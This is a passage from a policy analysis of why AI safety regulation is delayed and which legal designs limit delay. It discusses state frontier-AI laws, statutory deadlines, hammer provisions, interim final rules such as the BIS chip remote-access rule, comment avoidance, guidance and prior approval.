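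The main provisions in California and New York are self-executing, meaning they apply without an agency first writing a rule. Developers must publish a frontier AI framework, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, and report safety incidents to the state (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). They must also publish a report on each new model. California protects employees who report dangers (Center Forward, 2026). A state office has to receive the incident reports, but setting up a form and an inbox is much quicker than rulemaking. New York's oversight office may add details later through its own rules.

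These laws could start quickly partly because they leave the hardest questions to the developers. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer's framework must describe its risk thresholds, precautions and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The developer decides where to set the thresholds. It must update the framework every year, and if a change to a model requires a new version of the framework, it has 30 days to publish that version and justify the changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. The EU's high-risk duties are harder to start because the systems themselves must meet requirements, and somebody has to define what is good enough. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts take the same approach as the three state laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

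A developer cannot delay duties like these by asking for a better impact analysis. It can ask legislators for a later start date, ask the governor for amendments or a veto, or ask Congress to override the law. It can also sue, but a court would consider whether the law is constitutional, not whether the state estimated its costs properly.

Of the requirements in the three laws, Illinois's audits are the most likely to run late. An auditor can start without an agency rule by checking whether a developer follows its own published framework. Judging whether the framework is good enough is much harder without an agreed standard. If Illinois asks a standards committee to write one, it could face the same kind of delay as the EU.

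## Legal designs that limit delay

Congress can write a firm start date into a statute, as the EU did for general-purpose AI models, and it has several other ways to get a rule sooner. Most of them leave less time for analysis, comments or argument, so they can also produce worse rules.

### Statutory deadlines

If a statute sets no deadline, an agency only has to act "within a reasonable time", which judges interpret leniently. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* cites courts that accepted delays of up to five years in purely economic matters. One court found five months too long, but that case concerned a danger to public health that the agency had already studied thoroughly.

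A challenger has a much better chance of forcing an agency to act when the statute sets a deadline. Some courts order the agency to act whenever it has missed the deadline, while others still weigh its reasons for the delay. In either case, a court can decide when the agency must issue the rule but not what the rule contains. The statute must also say that the agency "shall" act. The D.C. Circuit refused to order a plan to protect river herring because the law said only that the government "may" write one.

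The best figures, from Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), show that the average rule in their data took 511 days and that a deadline shortened this by about 100 days, other things being equal. But agencies met their deadlines only 27% of the time, and Bertelli and Doherty's *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (2019) notes that some agencies never issue the required rule. Losing 100 days of delay would also cost a firm only a modest amount, about $14 million if the rule would cost it $50 million a year.

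When one rule has a deadline, agencies move staff to it from other rules. Gersen and O'Connell also warn that deadlines can lower the quality of decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found evidence of this at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where drugs approved shortly before a review deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and drugs that take until the deadline may simply be harder cases.

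### Hammer provisions

A hammer provision specifies what happens if the agency misses its deadline. In 1984 Congress banned certain hazardous wastes from land disposal unless the EPA decided within 32 months that the ban was unnecessary. Under a milder 1990 law on food labels, the FDA's proposed rules would become binding if it did not finish the final rules within 24 months. A third law withheld part of some offices' budgets until they issued a rule.

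A hammer removes a firm's reward for delay only if the fallback is worse for the firm than the rule. Suppose the rule would cost a firm $50 million a year and the fallback $80 million. Each year of delay after the deadline would cost the firm $30 million. If the fallback cost only $20 million, the firm would gain $30 million a year by holding up the rule. A cut in the agency's budget costs the firm nothing, so an opponent of the rule might welcome it.

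The Congressional Research Service considers hammers fairly effective. It cites Elizabeth Magill's case study of the food-label law, which found that the FDA substantially met the deadline although it habitually missed others. But the agency neglected other duties to do so, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably had too little time for some scientific questions.

A very harsh fallback may not be credible, because firms can expect the legislature to postpone it, as the EU postponed its high-risk duties.

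### Duties that need no rule

A self-executing duty, such as those in California's law on frontier developers, takes effect without further rule-making, so firms have no RIA to slow down. The evidence for this design comes from a few laws that mostly require disclosure, which is easier to write into a statute than a detailed safety requirement.

A legislature that writes detailed requirements into a statute has to get them right without a formal comment period, and it needs another statute to correct a mistake. If the wording is vague, firms and the government will argue about it in court instead of during rule-making. The legislature can reduce these problems by putting a basic duty and its start date in the statute and letting an agency add details later. Firms then have to meet the basic duty even if the agency is late.

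### Interim final rules

An interim final rule takes effect when the agency publishes it, and the public comments on it afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued one on AI chips in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips but could rent time on them in other countries.

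Exporters now need a license to send such chips to a data center if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that already serve these companies have 90 days to get a license.

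An interim rule saves time only once officials have agreed on what to do, and this policy took much longer than four days. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it was dropping the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the replacement came a year and a half later. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which the law firm WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. Political pressure may also have helped, since Lau and colleagues describe how a scandal at the chip company Nvidia had drawn attention to exports to China.

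Companies had no chance to point out problems in the published text before it bound them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers based in some countries, including Israel, will face immediate disruption unless they already have government approval. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the power to impose all of the rule. The bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to extend its authority to remote access.

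The government can suspend an interim rule as quickly as it issues one. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used an interim rule to extend export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. About six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the rule for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

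### Why an AI safety rule could not skip the same steps

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from notice and comment. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 goes further and exempts export controls from most of the APA, including its provisions on court review. A company can still bring some challenges, such as constitutional ones, but it cannot use the arbitrary-and-capricious test to attack a weak analysis.

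A rule on how American developers test their models would govern business inside the United States, so these exemptions would not normally apply. To skip the comment period, an agency would have to show "good cause", meaning that taking comments first would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Courts usually want evidence of an emergency. A statutory deadline is not enough by itself, though judges have sometimes accepted a very tight deadline combined with a complicated statute.

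The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines would therefore not let Commerce issue rules the way it issued its chip rule, and the bill requires notice and comment anyway. Congress could change the bill to allow interim rules, as some other statutes do. If an agency without that permission claims good cause to skip notice and comment and loses in court, it may have to start the rule-making again.

### When agencies avoid the comment period

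Agencies often claim exemptions from the usual comment period. In a GAO sample of rules from 2003 to 2010, they skipped it for 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules. *Strategic Avoidance and Rulemaking Procedures* (Bils, Carroll and Rothenberg, 2020) models how an agency decides whether to skip the comment period.

In the model, the agency chooses between two policies, one of which it favors, and has some private evidence about which is better for society. It can take comments, which takes time and may bring out evidence against its choice, or it can claim an exemption. A court then decides whether to uphold the policy. The court wants the better policy but also dislikes delay.

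Let *q* be the chance that the agency's favorite is the better policy, and let *δ* be the cost of delay to the court, where getting the better policy is worth 1. The agency can skip comments and still get its favorite if

δ > 1 − 2q

If *q* is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, so a court that puts the harm from delay at 0.3 will uphold the favorite without public comments, even though the favorite is 60% likely to be the worse policy.

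If delay costs the court less than the threshold, the result depends on how much the comment process costs the agency. Suppose that *q* is still 0.4, the agency's evidence is right 80% of the time, and getting its favorite is worth 100 to it:

| Cost of comments to the agency | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Over 93 | Issues the other policy without comments, whatever its evidence |
| 77 to 93 | Takes comments on its favorite if its evidence supports it; otherwise issues the other policy without comments |
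| 6 to 77 | The same, but sometimes takes comments on its favorite despite contrary evidence |
| Under 6 | Always takes comments on its favorite |

Adding procedures can therefore reduce public comment. It can also make an agency give up a policy that its own evidence supports, and a firm that prefers the other policy then gets it without submitting a comment.

Bils and colleagues found that less skilled agencies skipped public comment more often, which fits the model if agencies find the process burdensome. They also cite Connor Raso, who found that the EPA and OSHA avoided the normal procedure more than other agencies did after Congress passed a 1996 requirement that the two consult small-business panels. The two agencies may have wanted to save time, or to resist a Congress that opposed them. The model does not show whether exemptions are good or bad overall, because they save time but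 lose information.

### Guidance and voluntary agreements

An agency can also issue guidance, which explains how it reads the law or plans to enforce it. It can usually issue or reverse guidance without taking comments. But guidance does not bind firms, so to punish a firm, the agency has to prove that the firm broke a statute or a rule.

The bureau's advice on cloud computing shows how little protection guidance gives companies. Companies could cite its statement that providing computing power was not an export. But the bureau now says its 2023 rule already banned some of these services to Chinese companies, according to the National Law Review.

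An agency can also cancel a rule in practice by announcing that it will not enforce it. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations from January 2025 to November 2026, but the bureau never enforced it. Companies that opposed the rule got most of what they wanted when the bureau made this announcement in May 2025, and did not have to wait for a formal repeal.

Voluntary agreements are quicker still. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would have their models tested before release. The government needed no RIA, but it could not directly penalize a company that broke its promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads the public about its practices, though a vague promise is hard to prove false. A company can also withdraw from an agreement, as it can from the voluntary model reviews that President Trump set up in June 2026.

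Guidance and voluntary agreements are useful while an agency is writing a rule, or when firms mostly want to cooperate. They do little about a firm that gains from delay, because it can support an agreement and still oppose the rule.

### Shorter analyses

Christopher Carrigan and Stuart Shapiro propose that agencies do simpler, "back of the envelope" analyses while they are still choosing between options. They argue that agencies now produce long, complex analyses too late to affect the decision. Their proposal would probably save time, but they did not measure how much.

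A rough estimate is enough when better figures could not change the decision. If a rule would cost $50 million to $80 million a year and bring benefits of $300 million to $900 million, its benefits exceed its costs even in the worst case. If the benefits might be from $40 million to $120 million, more analysis could be worthwhile. The agency should also compare the rule with its alternatives, since a rule whose benefits easily exceed its costs may still be worse than another option.

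The main danger is that a court will strike down a rule because the agency left something out of its analysis, as happened to the asbestos ban. An agency cannot remove that risk alone, but Congress could reduce it by stating in the statute which costs and alternatives the agency must consider.

### Staff and funding

More staff can prevent a queue of rules. In the earlier example, the office of twelve analysts would need four more to keep up with its rules. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $800,000 a year, which is less than the average cost of one RIA in the CBO survey at today's prices. They would not shorten OIRA's reviews or the comment period.

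Congress can fund agency staff from the general budget or through fees. Drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992, and review times fell in the following years. The companies accepted the fees because they could not sell a drug until the FDA approved it. A firm that opposes a rule gains from delay, and may lobby against funding for the staff who write it. Fees can also make an agency too dependent on the companies it regulates.

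### Using AI to write rules

Some agencies hope AI can do part of the work of rule-making. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the government was using an AI tool to find rules to repeal, and that a housing department employee said the tool had made several errors in reading the law. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to have Google's Gemini draft rules, with the aim of going from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. These press reports describe plans and early use, and do not show that any rule took effect sooner.

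In a related area, the Administrative Conference asked in November 2026 for comments on how agencies should use generative AI when they decide individual cases, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

Faster drafting would shorten only part of the process. In the middle timetable for the FRONTIER Act, Commerce spends 300 of 600 days on drafting and answering comments. If AI halved that time, the rule would still take 450 days. Opponents can use AI too, and if it helps them raise twice as many technical points, the agency may save no time.

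Mistakes by AI could add more time than AI saves. Its output may cite a study that does not exist, omit an objection or include a reason that the agency's evidence does not support, and any of these could help a challenger in court. Using AI to sort comments by subject is safer than using it to write the answers, because staff can check a sample of the sorted comments. They would have to check every source and calculation in AI-written answers and cost estimates.

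### Prior approval

If a firm cannot sell a product until the agency approves it, delay costs the firm money, so the firm has good reason to supply complete data and answer questions quickly. New drugs need this kind of approval, and the November rule applies a similar requirement to some exports of AI chips.

An agency that must approve products may still be slow, because the public will blame officials for approving a dangerous product, while people who would have benefited from a delayed safe one may never know it. Suppose 20 products each wait six months for approval, and 19 of them are safe and would each bring users benefits of $200 million a year. The wait costs those users $1.9 billion, so the review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $1.9 billion of harm from the other product.

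Prior approval can also protect established firms. A start-up that spends $3 million a month needs an extra $36 million to survive a year's review, while a large competitor can cover its costs from existing sales. Competitors may also be able to object to the application, as the barge companies did when they opposed the Southern Railway's lower rates.

A law can exempt low-risk products, or approve a product automatically if the agency misses a deadline. Automatic approval limits the firm's losses, but it also rewards a firm for submitting an application that is hard to review in time. If an agency must write a rule before an approval system can start, firms gain from delaying that rule.

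### Which design fits which problem

| Design | Lack of staff | Risk in court | Firm's reward for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory deadline | Takes staff from other rules | Rushed work may raise it | Slightly smaller |
| Hammer provision | Takes staff from other rules | Rushed work may raise it | Gone if the fallback is worse for the firm |
| Self-executing duty | Needs few staff | No RIA to attack | Gone, unless firms can get the date moved |
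| Interim final rule | Puts off answering comments | High without an exemption | Gone once the rule takes effect |
| Shorter analysis | Helps | Higher unless the statute allows it | Smaller |
| More staff and money | Helps most | Lower if analysis improves | Smaller |
| Prior approval | Needs many reviewers | Firms can challenge refusals | Becomes a loss |
| Guidance or agreement | Needs few staff | Low, because it binds nobody | Mostly unchanged |

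If an agency lacks staff, a deadline or statutory hammer without extra funding mainly moves the delay to other rules. If fear of lawsuits causes the delay, more analysts can help, but Congress can help more by writing clear duties and specifying what analysis is enough. Neither change stops a firm from benefiting from delay. To do that, the law has to burden the firm while it waits, through a duty already in force, a strict fallback rule or a ban on selling without approval.

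Congress could combine several of these designs in the FRONTIER Act by funding the new office, setting a deadline for Commerce's proposed minimum requirements, and making the proposal binding if the final rule is late. Developers would then gain little by delaying the final rule, unless they preferred the proposal. Commerce would still have to publish the proposal on time, so funding the office would matter as much as making the proposal binding.
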